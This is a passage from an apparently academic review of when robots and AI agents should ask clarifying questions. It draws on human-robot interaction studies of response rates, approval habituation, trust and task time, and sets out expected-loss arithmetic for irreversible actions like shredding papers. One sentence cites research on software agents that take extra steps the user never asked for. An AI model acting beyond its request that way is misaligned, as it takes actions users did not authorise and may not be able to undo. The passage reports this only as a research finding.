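The participants in these sessions had come to teach Simon, and its questions helped them do that. None of them was waiting for it to finish a job. A person who says "Put the papers away" wants the papers gone and may be busy with something else by the time the robot asks where. That person might therefore answer less often than Simon's teachers did, but might also answer more often, because the answer decides where their own papers end up.

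### Complaints about the most successful mode

Constant questions got the most answers and the best teaching. People also rated that mode the easiest on average, at 2.17 on a scale where 7 is the hardest, compared with about 3 for each of the others. One person said it was easy "because I didn't have to think". But people also complained of feeling bombarded with questions or feeling unnecessary, and one wrote that Simon "constantly asked questions, it was annoying". They felt that Simon had more control in this mode, rating it 4.46 on a scale where 7 meant complete control, compared with 3.25 for each of the two modes with fewer questions.

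A designer who looked only at compliance would therefore have chosen the mode that made some people feel they had no part in the session. But people most enjoyed the mode in which they invited questions, rating it 6.04 out of 7. They gave 5.46 to each of the other two modes with questions and 4.92 to the one without any. Several teachers criticized every mode. Some found the timing random when Simon chose when to ask, and some found having to invite questions extra work.

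The researchers then asked all 24 people whether they preferred to invite questions or let Simon decide when to ask. Two thirds preferred to invite them. The other third preferred to let Simon decide, because it took less effort and seemed more balanced. Even if the population were evenly divided, a sample this small would split at least this unevenly about 15 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that most people prefer to invite questions. It is better evidence that both preferences are common. Constant questioning wasn't one of the choices, so the study doesn't show how many people would have picked it.

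People who are learning ask more than six or seven questions in a lesson themselves. Cakmak and Thomaz showed 12 people videos of four tasks, such as scooping and pouring with a block, and had them question the experimenter before and while they tried each one. They asked about 41 questions each, or ten per task, and four fifths were yes-or-no questions. The researchers required at least three questions per task and encouraged more, and the experimenter was there to answer, so the study doesn't show how many questions a busy person would accept. It does suggest that a long run of questions isn't strange when both sides have set aside the time.

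### Questions that have nothing to do with the request

An agent can also ask for information it doesn't need yet. A robot putting papers away might ask where the batteries go, in case someone later asks it to fetch them. The answer doesn't help with the current request, so a robot that considers only that request will never ask.

*Opportunistic Active Learning for Grounding Natural Language Descriptions*, by Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, tested how people react to a robot's questions. A participant described one of four objects on a table to a robot with an arm, in words such as "a yellow bottle with water filled in it". Before guessing which object the person meant, the robot asked about other objects on side tables. It asked whether a certain word described one of them, or whether the person could point out one that the word did describe. One version asked three questions, all about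 words in the person's own description. The inquisitive version asked five, which could be about any word it had heard from anyone, so a person who had asked for "a blue cylinder" might have to say whether something else was heavy.

The experiment had three rounds, with five new people for each version of the robot in each round. In the first, neither version had heard any words before, so the inquisitive one asked two more questions on the same topic. In the second, it could ask about words from the first round. In the third, both versions asked three questions about the current description, so that any difference came from what they had learned earlier.

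The inquisitive robot picked the right object more often in every round, including the third. The other robot did slightly worse than chance. In the second round, people agreed a little more strongly that the inquisitive robot asked too many questions. They didn't in the first round, although it asked two extra questions then too, so the change of subject may have bothered them rather than the number of questions. They still rated the inquisitive robot as more fun and were more willing to say they would use one like it to fetch things from another room.

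With five people in each group, these ratings could easily have come out differently. The inquisitive robot was also right more often, and people may have liked it for that despite its questions. People who say they would use a robot also may not keep using it for a month.

The extra questions helped the robot only if it heard the same words again. Of the 70 different words that people used in the third round, 46 had come up in an earlier round. Each participant took part in only one round, so the benefit of their answers went to other people. In a home, the person who answers a question is more likely to benefit from it later, which gives them a better reason to put up with being asked.

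Even then, the robot should usually wait to ask about the batteries unless nobody will be around when it needs to know. Suppose answering now takes a person half a minute, and without the answer the robot would lose an average of two minutes searching an empty house. Asking now is then worthwhile if the chance that someone will send the robot for batteries is more than 25 percent.

### People who didn't give the instruction

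Robots in offices and public places often need help from people who have asked them for nothing. These requests test people's patience more, because those who answer may get no benefit. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2021) surveyed potential helpers about how far they would go to help a robot, when it could interrupt them and how often they would help. They used the answers in a planning method that weighs waiting for someone to pass by against going to find someone in an office. The method is designed to limit both the number of offices disturbed and the time taken.

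In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (2021), Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues paid 140 people to play an office worker in a simple online game. The players hurried between rooms to maintain computers and lost points if they were late, while a mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Players led the robot to the right room in 29.3 percent of the 1,260 requests, clicked "Can't Help" in 21.3 percent, and ignored the robot in 45.3 percent. In the remaining 4.1 percent, they agreed to help but led it to the wrong place or stopped at once.

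About one in eight of the people who agreed to help therefore didn't give the robot what it needed, and counting only acceptances would have missed this. People also didn't reply twice as often as they refused. After a refusal, the robot can try something else, but when it gets no reply, it has to decide how long to wait.

Low response rates also occur outside games. Nanavati and colleagues cite an earlier study in a real office, where 37 percent of the occupants noticed a robot asking for help but didn't interact with it. They also cite findings that people help more when a robot asks politely, explains why it needs help or says the matter is urgent. Their own robot used polite wording, so politeness doesn't guarantee an answer.

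Useful answers can also be hard for a robot to use. In *I Can’t Help Myself!* (Liang, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), a robot asked strangers for directions. They described shapes, distances and connections between places in ordinary language, and a robot still has to work out what such answers mean.

In the example of the papers on the desk, the break-even error probability was 5 percent if everyone answered. It would rise to about 6 percent if people answered 79 percent of the time, and to 17 percent if they answered 29 percent of the time. But leading a robot through an office takes much longer than saying "shelf", and one player thought the robot should ask the employees responsible for it. The person who gave an instruction will probably answer a short question about it more often than these players helped.

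### Busy people, repeated requests and differences between people

Nanavati and colleagues varied how busy the players were and how often the robot asked for help. Busy players helped less. More frequent requests had no significant effect on players with free time, but the busier players were, the more these requests discouraged them.

The researchers fitted a model that gives the probability of help as 1/(1 + exp(−*f*)), where

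*f* = *h* − 0.05 − 5.90*b* − 8.60*b*ρ.

Here *b* is how busy the person is, from 0 (no deadline) to 1 (no time to spare), and ρ is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help. The person's helpfulness, *h*, is zero for a typical person and varies with a standard deviation of about 2.4. Because ρ appears only multiplied by *b*, repeated requests have no effect in the model when the person has no deadline.

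The next table shows what the model implies for a typical person and for people one standard deviation less or more helpful. About one person in six is less helpful than those in the first column, and about one in six is more helpful than those in the last.

| Situation | Less helpful person | Typical person | More helpful person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 8% | 49% | 92% |
| Just enough time to help, robot asks at one encounter in five | 3% | 24% | 78% |
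| Just enough time to help, robot asks every time | 1% | 11% | 58% |
| Barely enough time for own work, robot asks at one encounter in five | 1% | 7% | 46% |
| Barely enough time for own work, robot asks every time | under 1% | 1% | 8% |

People's likelihood of helping varies at least as much from person to person as from situation to situation. A more helpful person who is pressed for time is about as likely to help as a typical person with nothing to do. The exact percentages are less certain than this pattern, because in the model help can only fall steadily as requests become more frequent, and the players' behaviour looked more irregular.

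In a second experiment, with 100 players, the robot used this model to decide whether to ask. It earned 1 point for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 for each request, and without help it could only pick one of 31 rooms at random. Help raised its expected score by about 0.97 points, so asking was worthwhile if the chance of getting help was above roughly 21 percent. By that standard, the robot should ask a typical person who is free, or who has a little time and hasn't had many requests. It should ask the more helpful person in every situation except the last, and shouldn't ask the less helpful person at all.

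The planning method starts with an estimate of how helpful a person is and updates it after each response. The robot may ask a stranger partly to improve that estimate. With the full model, it asked an average of 7.8 times per game of 20 encounters, compared with 9.6 for a version that ignored differences between people and 10.4 for one that ignored how busy they were. The full model got slightly more help than either, and people refused or ignored its requests 3.9 times per game, compared with 6.4 and 6.9 for the other two versions.

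### Approving without reading

If a robot asks for approval before every action, and nearly every action is fine, the person may start to say "yes" without listening, which is called habituation. A log of the exchanges would still show perfect compliance, because the person responds every time.

Suppose the robot plans to put some papers in the drawer, with a 95 percent chance of being right, and a mistake would waste ten minutes. A request for approval takes three seconds to answer. If the person considers every request and corrects every mistake, each request prevents an average of 30 seconds of wasted time. If they consider only one in ten and approve the rest automatically, each prevents an average of three seconds, no more than it takes to answer. In that case, a "yes" should raise the robot's confidence only from 95 to about 95.5 percent, but a robot that assumes the person was paying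 attention will treat it as proof.

Asking for fewer approvals could then prevent more mistakes. Suppose a robot plans 20 actions in a day. Eighteen each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the other two each have a 41 percent chance. If the robot asks about all 20 and the person considers one request in ten, approval saves about one minute. If it asks only about the two doubtful actions and the person considers both, approval saves more than eight minutes. This depends on people paying more attention when they get fewer requests, which is plausible, but none of the experiments above tested it.

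Some of Simon's teachers described something similar. One said that the constant questions "turned my brain off", and Cakmak and colleagues warn that a teacher who lets the robot take over may lose track of what the robot has learned. The teachers were labelling paper shapes and had no harmful action to approve, so their comments can't show how often people would approve a mistake without checking.

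Questions that need more than a "yes" may instead make people think harder. Semafor's *Jack Clark* (2026) reports that Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, believes clarifying questions from its chatbot Claude make people "engage their brain more". The article suggests that users may not want the extra effort. Neither claim comes with data, but the type of question matters for design, because a person can say "yes" to "Shall I put these in the drawer?" without listening but has to listen to answer "Where do these go?"

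### Is there a right number of questions?

None of these experiments supports a fixed limit on questions that would suit everyone. Simon's teachers answered a larger share of its questions when it asked twice as many. In the first round of Thomason and colleagues' experiment, five questions drew no more complaints than three. Nanavati and colleagues found no number of requests at which people in general stopped helping. They also found that how often the robot asked mattered only when people were busy.

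A limit on the number of questions prevents endless questioning, but any single limit will be too low for some people and too high for others. Cakmak and colleagues recommend that a robot avoid questions whose answers it doesn't need, since such questions make people less confident that answering is worthwhile. They also expect the best way of asking to depend on the user.

The robot can learn some of this from a few exchanges. Suppose half of all people answer 90 percent of a robot's questions and the other half answer 30 percent, so a stranger has a 60 percent chance of answering. If the stranger answers the first question, the chance that they answer the next one rises to 75 percent. If they ignore it, the chance falls to about 38 percent. For the papers, the break-even error probability would then be about 7 percent after an answer and about 13 percent after an ignored question.

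But a person may ignore one question only because they are on the phone. Nanavati and colleagues made their robot update its belief more slowly than the usual formula would, because people had many reasons for not helping that the model left out. Some of the players said they didn't feel like helping at that moment.

A person can also tell the robot how they want it to ask. A setting could offer the choice that Simon's teachers faced, between inviting questions and letting the robot decide when to ask. Waiting for an invitation is risky when an instruction is unclear, because someone who thinks "Put the papers away" is clear has no reason to invite a question about it. A robot set to wait for an invitation would still need permission to ask without one when a wrong guess could do serious harm.

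A robot that learns which people answer its questions will ask those people most often. In a family, the most patient person could end up answering for everyone else. Nanavati and colleagues raise this problem for workplaces, where they think it could put more of the burden on women. Earlier research found that women are more helpful on average or under more pressure to help. They suggest adding a penalty each time the robot goes back to the same person.

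## Effects on trust and on total task time

A question can improve or worsen people's opinion of the robot that asks it. Someone who hears "Drawer or shelf?" learns that the robot doesn't know where papers go, and may conclude that it isn't very capable. But the question may also make the robot seem careful, and may prevent a mistake that would have damaged trust more.

Both predictions can be true at once. Suppose each question lowers a person's trust by 1 point on a 100-point scale and each mistake lowers it by 10. Asking then protects trust, on average, when the chance of a wrong guess is above 10 percent. This is the break-even rule with points of trust in place of minutes. If people take questions as a sign of care, a question raises trust even when the guess would have been right. But people hear every question and never see the mistakes that the questions prevented, so they may underrate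 a robot that asks.

### Trust, perceived competence and reliance

*Do Mistakes Matter?* (Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson, 2024) uses a common definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Perceived competence is a narrower judgment about how well the robot does its job. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the robot to work alone or using its results without checking them. Someone may think a robot is good at tidying and still not trust it with tax forms, and someone in a hurry may rely on a robot they don't trust.

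Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but reliance needs a different test. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) measured it by having a robot recommend wrong answers on five test items and counting how often people chose them.

Behaviour can also be a misleading guide to trust. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found strong evidence that people correct a robot more when they trust it more, the opposite of its hypothesis. The paper suggests that people expect a lot from a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. A robot that receives many corrections may therefore still have its owner's trust.

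### Robots whose questions prevent mistakes

The most direct test with a robot is in *Mixed Reality as a Bidirectional Communication Interface for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Rosen, Whitney and colleagues. Eighty people wearing headsets each made 18 requests for objects from a robot by speaking, pointing and looking. The six objects included identical markers and glasses, so the robot often couldn't tell which one a person meant. One group's robot never asked and waited until it was confident. Another group's robot could ask about an object by looking or pointing at it. The third group's robot asked by making a sphere appear over the object in the person's headset.

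| | Never asks | Asks by looking or pointing | Asks through the headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 72% | 82% | 93% |
| Average time per request | 7.6 seconds | 8.1 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Trust (0 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.90 | 5.40 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 29.9 | 24.1 | 19.0 |

Taken together, the two groups whose robots asked questions gave significantly higher trust ratings and reported significantly less workload than the group whose robot didn't. Half of the trust questionnaire was about reliability and the other half used words such as "capable" and "skilled", so it also measured perceived competence. The higher ratings therefore count against the prediction that asking makes a robot look incompetent.

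The evidence is weaker for a robot without a headset display. Given the spread of the ratings, the 0.45-point difference in trust between the robot that never asked and the one that looked or pointed could easily be due to chance. Most of the evidence for higher trust therefore comes from the headset version, which was also the fastest and most accurate. People may have trusted it because it made few mistakes, regardless of what they thought of its questions.

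In *HARPS* (2021), people gave a robot information to help it catch a target. *HARPS* reports that the robot's follow-up questions improved its performance and significantly increased trust, so this study also can't separate the effect of being asked on trust from the effect of better results.

### Questions followed by a flawed answer

Researchers have to keep the number of mistakes the same whether or not the agent asks in order to separate them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this online with 180 people and a chat assistant. Each person dealt with three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, and received three prepared recommendations. One recommendation met all the stated requirements, and each of the other two broke one. For half the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and followed their answers.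 For the other half, it asked nothing and picked the preferences at random.

The questions didn't significantly change people's trust in the assistant, but they made people more satisfied and more likely to feel that it understood what mattered to them. People also relied on the assistant more when it asked questions. They accepted 52 percent of its flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 percent without questions, and 76 percent of its correct ones, compared with 61 percent.

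Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations fitted people's preferences better. But the additional errors people accepted were mostly in the parts of the recommendation that the assistant had asked about. For example, it might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a suitable lock that would arrive after the deadline. People accepted 60 percent of recommendations with an error of this kind, compared with 43 percent when the error was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treated a topic as settled once they had discussed it, though the researchers can't separate this from the appeal of a recommendation that followed the person's own choice.

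If people accept 52 percent of errors after questions and 39 percent otherwise, the questions must prevent at least a quarter of the errors to keep the number of accepted errors from rising. A good clarifying question may do this, but a question about a minor preference may not. The threshold could differ in ordinary use, where people would probably see far fewer errors than in this experiment.

Together with the results from Rosen and colleagues, this suggests that asking raises trust mainly by preventing mistakes. The comparison is tentative because one study used a robot and the other a chat program. Trust in the same system may also differ between settings. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), ratings of trust and competence averaged 5.74 in an online study and 4.87 in a later study in which people handled real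 wires and a lamp. Participants in both studies found the system about equally helpful.

Neither experiment compares people's trust after a robot asks a question with their trust after it guesses wrong on the same task. Zheng and colleagues measured trust only once, after everyone had seen two flawed recommendations. A direct test would randomly assign people to a robot that guesses right, guesses wrong, or asks and then gets it right, and would measure trust immediately afterwards. A fourth group, whose robot asks and still gets it wrong, would show whether people are more forgiving of a mistake when the robot asked first.

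### Asking for help instead of giving up

*VADER* (Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for physical help makes a robot look less capable. The researchers told a robot to clear a table in an office kitchen and blocked its way with two chairs. In one session it could ask the participant for help, and in the other it gave up without asking. Nineteen volunteers took part in both sessions, in varying order, and the researchers analysed answers from 18 of them.

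After each session, people rated eight statements on a seven-point scale, including two about trusting the robot with this task and similar tasks. Only one rating showed a statistically significant difference. When the robot had asked for help, people agreed more strongly that they had been able to help it (4.42 against 1.53). Ahn and colleagues conclude that asking didn't make their robot seem incompetent.

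That conclusion is too strong for a small study that found no clear difference. The robot that asked always finished the job and the other one didn't, yet people didn't rate the first as significantly more successful. If the questionnaire didn't detect so large a difference, it could also have missed a change in trust. Some of its statements also assumed that the robot had asked for help, which made no sense after the session in which it hadn't.

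Delay may also have hidden a benefit of asking for help. Sessions in which the robot asked took more than 15 minutes, compared with about 5 for the others, and the robot spent over 65 percent of that time waiting for a language model on remote computers. Without the waiting, it would have finished in roughly the time the other robot took to fail. People were also watching the robot throughout, whereas in ordinary use it would interrupt someone who was doing something else. The robot already knew what it had been asked to do, so the study provides little evidence about clarifying questions.

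### Mistakes, and a considerate manner

Asking can protect trust by preventing mistakes only if mistakes lower trust. Wald and colleagues tested whether they do by deliberately making two care robots fail. One robot wiped shaving cream off a person's leg, the other fed people with a spoon, and neither asked questions. Ten younger adults tried both robots, and nine older adults tried only the feeding robot. In each task, the first three attempts went well and the next six included three mistakes, such as stopping the wipe early or tilting the spoon so that food fell on the person.

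The younger adults rated both robots lower after the first mistakes. Their ratings of the bathing robot then returned almost to the starting level, even though the robot kept making mistakes, while their ratings of the feeding robot stayed low. Wald and colleagues suggest that the bathing mistakes may have seemed less serious. The older adults' ratings didn't change significantly, but only four of the nine said they had noticed a mistake. The change in ratings didn't differ significantly between the age groups, so the study doesn't show that older people are more forgiving.

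In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), which used construction-style tasks, trust rose quickly after a success and fell sharply after a failure. An apology restored only part of the lost trust, and people became less willing to give the robot another task after as few as two errors. The paper recommends that a robot switch to asking for confirmation after repeated errors. In both studies, the robot performed the action badly. A robot that misunderstands the instruction and carefully puts papers in the wrong place might lose less trust, or lose it only days later when someone looks for them.

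A robot's manner can also affect trust. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 29 people each solve puzzles with one of two versions of a small talking robot. The neutral version answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences. The responsive version also offered encouragement, sympathy and unrequested help when the person seemed to be struggling.

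Heron and Lau based their main analysis on 24 people, leaving out five sessions in which the robot could hardly understand the person's speech. Those who had the responsive version rated it 67 out of 100 on one trust scale, compared with 39 for the neutral version, and 77 compared with 59 on another. The two groups' puzzle scores didn't differ significantly. With all 29 people included, the estimated effect on trust fell by about half and was no longer clearly different from zero.

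This supports the idea that people trust a robot more when it seems to care about them, but it doesn't test clarifying questions. In one of the puzzles, the person asked the robot questions. The responsive version also gave useful guidance more often (84 percent of exchanges, compared with 68 percent), so people may have trusted it because it helped them more. In the earlier study of a robot that asked students where they were going, questions alone lowered its helpfulness ratings.

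### Counting all the time a task takes

A fair comparison of asking and guessing has to include the time for each question and answer and the time to fix each wrong guess. Suppose a robot takes 2 minutes to put papers away, half a minute to ask and get an answer, and 10 minutes to fix a mistake. If it never asks, it gets two tasks out of ten wrong.

| | Robot guesses | Robot asks |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) task | 2 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
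| Average task | 4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Longest task | 12 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Ten tasks in total | 40 minutes | 25 minutes |

Asking makes eight of the ten tasks longer but saves 15 minutes overall. A researcher who reported only the median, or stopped timing when the robot put the papers down, would conclude that asking slows the robot. The owner might think so too, because asking adds a delay to every task and long repairs are rare.

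A question can add far more to the total task time than to the time the person spends on it. If the owner is out and replies after an hour, the question adds an hour to the task but only a few seconds to the owner's work. That delay matters to someone whose papers must be ready by noon, while someone with no deadline may care only about the time spent answering.

Total task time should also include the time people spend checking the result. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered questions spent about 46 seconds less reading and evaluating each recommendation, not counting the time they took to answer. Less checking saves time when the recommendation is right, but people may lose far more time later if they miss an error.

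Some performance measures combine accuracy with the number of questions asked but leave out the time it takes to fix mistakes. *PACT* (2026) divides the share of steps on which a robot helps correctly by one plus the number of questions per step, which treats each question as an extra step. A robot that is right 80 percent of the time without asking scores 0.80. If it asks one question at every step and is always right, it scores only 0.50. Even if it asks only when it would otherwise have been wrong, it scores 0.83. The measure discourages needless questions, but it gives a mistake that takes ten minutes to fix the same weight as one that takes ten seconds.

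### A robot that decides when to ask

In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues measured time and accuracy for a robot that chose when to ask. Sixteen people requested one of six objects (two bowls, two markers and two spoons) by speaking and pointing. For half of the people, the objects were close together and far from the person, so the robot often couldn't tell which of two identical objects they were pointing at. For the other half, the objects were far apart.

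Each person made 18 requests to each of three versions of the robot. One version never asked questions. Another always asked at least one, pointing at an object and saying "This one?", and kept asking until it was 95 percent sure. The selective version planned with a POMDP in which a correct choice earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 12.5, and each question lost 6. A wrong choice was therefore 22.5 points worse than a right one. By the break-even rule, a question that would reveal the right object was worth asking if the chance of error without it was above 6/22.5, or about 27 percent.

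| Selective asking compared with | Time per request | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking, objects close together | 0.59 seconds longer (not significant) | 11.1 points higher |
| Always asking, objects close together | 1.05 seconds shorter | no significant difference |
| Never asking, objects far apart | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Always asking, objects far apart | 3.28 seconds shorter | no significant difference |

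Selective asking kept most of the speed of never asking when the request was clear, and avoided many errors when it wasn't. Over both layouts, it was 2.17 seconds, or 25 percent, faster than always asking. The extra questions didn't make the robot more accurate, because the speech software could mishear each reply, such as hearing "yes" as "hand". The robot that never asked also lost time unexpectedly, because it could only wait when it was unsure, and people didn't realize that it needed more information.

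Whitney and colleagues stopped the clock when the robot chose an object, so their times exclude fixing errors. With the objects close together, selective asking took 0.59 seconds longer per request than never asking but prevented about 11 errors per 100 requests. It therefore saves time if fixing an error takes more than 5.3 seconds (0.59/0.111). Just repeating the request would probably take longer, since the average request in this layout took 9.3 seconds. The same calculation for the robot that looked and pointed in Rosen and colleagues' experiment gives a break-even time of about 5 seconds.

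The exact differences are less certain than the published tests suggest. Only eight people used each layout, and the tests seem to treat one person's repeated requests as independent, which makes small differences look more reliable than they are. The way a robot asks also affects the time. Pointing is slow because the arm has to move and each gesture can rule out only one object. *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (2022) compared Whitney and colleagues' method with a planner that can ask about an object's attributes. The newer planner was the most accurate of the three POMDP methods tested, at 93 percent, and needed the fewest questions, 1.71 on average.

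### Evidence from single sessions

The best-replicated result is that a robot picks the right object more often if it can ask when a request is ambiguous. Whitney and colleagues found this with 16 people and Rosen and colleagues with 80, although both experiments came from the same university department and used similar tasks. Two studies found that robots whose questions improved their performance also earned more trust. Several found that errors lower trust, but the size and duration of the drop varied with the task. The finding that people accept more errors after clarifying questions comes from one online experiment, and the effect of a responsive manner comes from one small pilot.

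We also can't learn much about long-term use from these experiments. The people who requested objects from robots, judged the chat assistant's recommendations or solved puzzles with the talking robot each took part in one session, usually of half an hour or less. They didn't have to live with a wrong choice afterwards. Someone who accepted a flawed recommendation at home might find the mistake a week later and start checking everything the assistant suggests, or stop using it.

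Over several weeks, how questions affect time and trust would also depend on whether the robot remembers the answers. If a half-minute question settles where papers go for the next 20 tasks, it adds an average of only 1.5 seconds to each. A robot that asks the same question every evening adds half a minute each time and gives its owner good reason to trust it less. To measure this, researchers would need to leave robots in homes for weeks and record the questions, the mistakes, the time spent on repairs and how often people check the robot's work.

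## How irreversible actions change the decision to ask

In the object-fetching experiments, a robot that guessed wrong picked the wrong marker, and the person could ask again. A robot with a shredder, or a software agent that can delete files, can make a mistake that nobody can undo. A wrong guess can therefore do more harm, but often the agent should do something safer without asking, and sometimes one answer isn't enough to justify going ahead.

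### Acting first when a mistake is easy to undo

When someone can correct a wrong guess, the loss *L* is the time they take to notice and point out the mistake, plus the time it takes to undo it. In the table's illustrative figures, noticing and pointing out the mistake takes half a minute, the same as answering a question, while the time to undo it grows.

| What the robot did wrong | Time to undo | *L* | Break-even error probability |
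|---|---|---|---|
| Put the papers on the wrong shelf | 0.5 minutes | 1 minute | 50% |
| Filed them in the wrong binder | 2 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 20% |
| Packed them into a box in the attic | 9.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 5% |
| Posted them to the wrong office | 99.5 minutes | 100 minutes | 0.5% |
| Shredded them, so the owner needs new copies | 599.5 minutes | 600 minutes | 0.08% |

A robot with a 20 percent chance of error should guess in the first case and announce what it did. Asking and guessing are equally good in the second case, and the robot should ask in the other three.

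Acting without asking first only works if the person finds out about the mistake. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) examines software agents that do more than the user asked. Under its grading criteria, an agent gets credit for clearly disclosing an extra step and explaining how to undo it, but only if the step can be undone.

Even an undo that nearly always works can leave a large expected loss. Suppose deleted files stay in a recycle folder for 30 days. Restoring a file takes one minute, but recreating it after the folder has been emptied takes 600. If people notice 98 percent of wrong deletions in time, the average loss per wrong deletion is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 600, or about 13 minutes, of which 12 come from the unnoticed 2 percent. If asking takes half a minute, the agent should ask when its chance of error is above about 4 percent. Had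 it assumed that the undo always worked, it would have set the threshold at 50 percent.

### High stakes change the default action first

Now suppose the person says, "Get rid of these papers." The robot estimates an 80 percent chance that the person wants them shredded and a 20 percent chance that the person wants them stored out of sight. If it shreds them by mistake, the owner spends 600 minutes getting new copies. If it stores them by mistake, someone spends 2 minutes fetching and shredding them. Asking takes half a minute.

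If the robot can't ask, shredding has an expected loss of 0.2 × 600 = 120 minutes, and storing has an expected loss of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 minutes. The robot should store the papers as a safe default, even though the person probably meant shredding. If it can ask, it should, because a reliable answer would prevent the remaining 1.6 minutes of expected loss, and asking saves 1.1 minutes on average.

With two interpretations and two actions, a reliable answer is worth the smaller of the two expected losses. The simple break-even rule would value the answer at 120 minutes, but that rule applies only when the two mistakes are equally bad, and here they aren't. The next table changes only the loss from wrongly shredding the papers.

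| Loss from wrongly shredding | Best action without asking | Value of a reliable answer | Best choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Shred | 0.2 minutes | Shred without asking |
| 5 minutes | Shred | 1 minute | Ask |
| 600 minutes | Store | 1.6 minutes | Ask |
| 6,000 minutes | Store | 1.6 minutes | Ask |

The answer becomes more valuable as the loss from wrongly shredding the papers rises to 8 minutes. Above that, the robot would store the papers if it didn't ask, so the value of the answer stays at 1.6 minutes however large the loss is. This helps when nobody can say what the papers are worth, because the right decision is the same whether the loss is 60 minutes or 6,000.

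A robot also doesn't always need to ask when the stakes are high. If storing the papers by mistake wastes only half a minute, perhaps because the shredder is next to the cupboard, the expected loss from storing them is 0.4 minutes. Asking would take longer than that, so the robot should store the papers without asking.

Answers are most valuable when no safe default exists. Suppose the papers list customers' bank details and visitors will soon have access to the cupboard, so that wrongly storing the papers is also as bad as losing 600 minutes. The expected loss is then 120 minutes for shredding and 480 for storing. The answer is worth 120 minutes, so the robot should interrupt almost any activity to get it.

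### When one "yes" isn't enough

In the earlier case where wrongly storing the papers loses 2 minutes, suppose the robot mishears 5 percent of answers. It asks, "Do you want these shredded?" and hears "yes". The chance of hearing "yes" is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77 percent, and in 1 percent of all cases the robot hears "yes" from someone who wants the papers kept. After a "yes", the chance that shredding is wrong is 0.01/0.77, or 1.3 percent. Even that small chance gives shredding an expected loss of about 7.8 minutes, compared with about 2 for storing.

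The robot should therefore store the papers whichever answer it gets, so asking a single question doesn't help. The question would only add half a minute to the 1.6 minutes that storing loses on average.

A second question can change this. Suppose the robot asks again only after a "yes" and shreds the papers only after two. If the errors are independent, the average losses are:

- questions: 0.5 + 0.77 × 0.5 = 0.885 minutes
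- wrongly shredding: 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 600 = 0.3 minutes
- wrongly storing: 0.8 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) × 2 = 0.156 minutes

The total is about 1.34 minutes, which is less than the expected loss from storing the papers without asking. This supports the repeated confirmation that many programs require before they delete something. The robot doesn't need to ask again after a "no", because it can already store the papers safely. It doesn't need a third "yes" either, because shredding after two has an expected loss of about 0.4 minutes, less than the time another question would take.

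If wrongly shredding the papers lost 6,000 minutes, the robot would need three answers instead of two. Asking three times would bring the total to about 1.62 minutes, slightly more than storing the papers without asking. So when a mistake would lose enough time, the safe default is better than repeated confirmation.

The calculation also depends heavily on the errors being independent. A noisy room could make the robot mishear twice, and someone thinking of a different pile of papers will probably say "yes" both times. If a wrong first "yes" is followed by a second wrong one more than about 9 percent of the time, storing without asking is better again. A second question should therefore give the person a new chance to notice the mistake, for example by naming the top document in the pile. Repeating the first question may only encourage the automatic approval described earlier.

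The robot could instead put the papers in a box and announce that it will shred them on Friday unless someone objects. The person then doesn't have to answer a question, but the robot treats silence as approval. This does better than asking twice only if people object to about 99 percent of mistakes before Friday.

### How people weigh doubt against the losses

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make a similar trade-off. In their first experiment, 125 people chose responses to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" Participants could list every drink, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The full list had four or eight drinks. Customers were either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want a particular one.

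The full list is a safe default because it always includes what the customer wants, but it takes longer to give. The researchers' model scores the right short answer as 1, the wrong one as 0 and the full list as 1 minus a penalty. The expected regret of the best answer is then the chance that the short answer is wrong or the penalty for the full list, whichever is smaller. This is the same calculation as for the shredder. Writing *R* for expected regret, the chance that a person asks is

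1/(1 + exp(−τ(*R* − *c*))).

People are more likely to ask when *R* is higher, and *c* sets the level of regret at which they ask half the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated τ at 3.6 and *c* at 0.18. Their average estimates imply the following:

| Situation | Short answer wrong | Penalty for full list | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four drinks, preference fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
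| Four drinks, preference unclear | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Eight drinks, preference fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Eight drinks, preference unclear | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |

People's choices showed the same pattern. With eight drinks, they asked more often when the preference was unclear. With four, they listed everything more often when it was unclear, but uncertainty made no detectable difference to how often they asked. The full model also predicted the responses better than versions that ignored either uncertainty or the penalty. But with these estimates, it implies that people would ask about a third of the time even if nothing were at stake, so it would probably need changes to apply to other situations.

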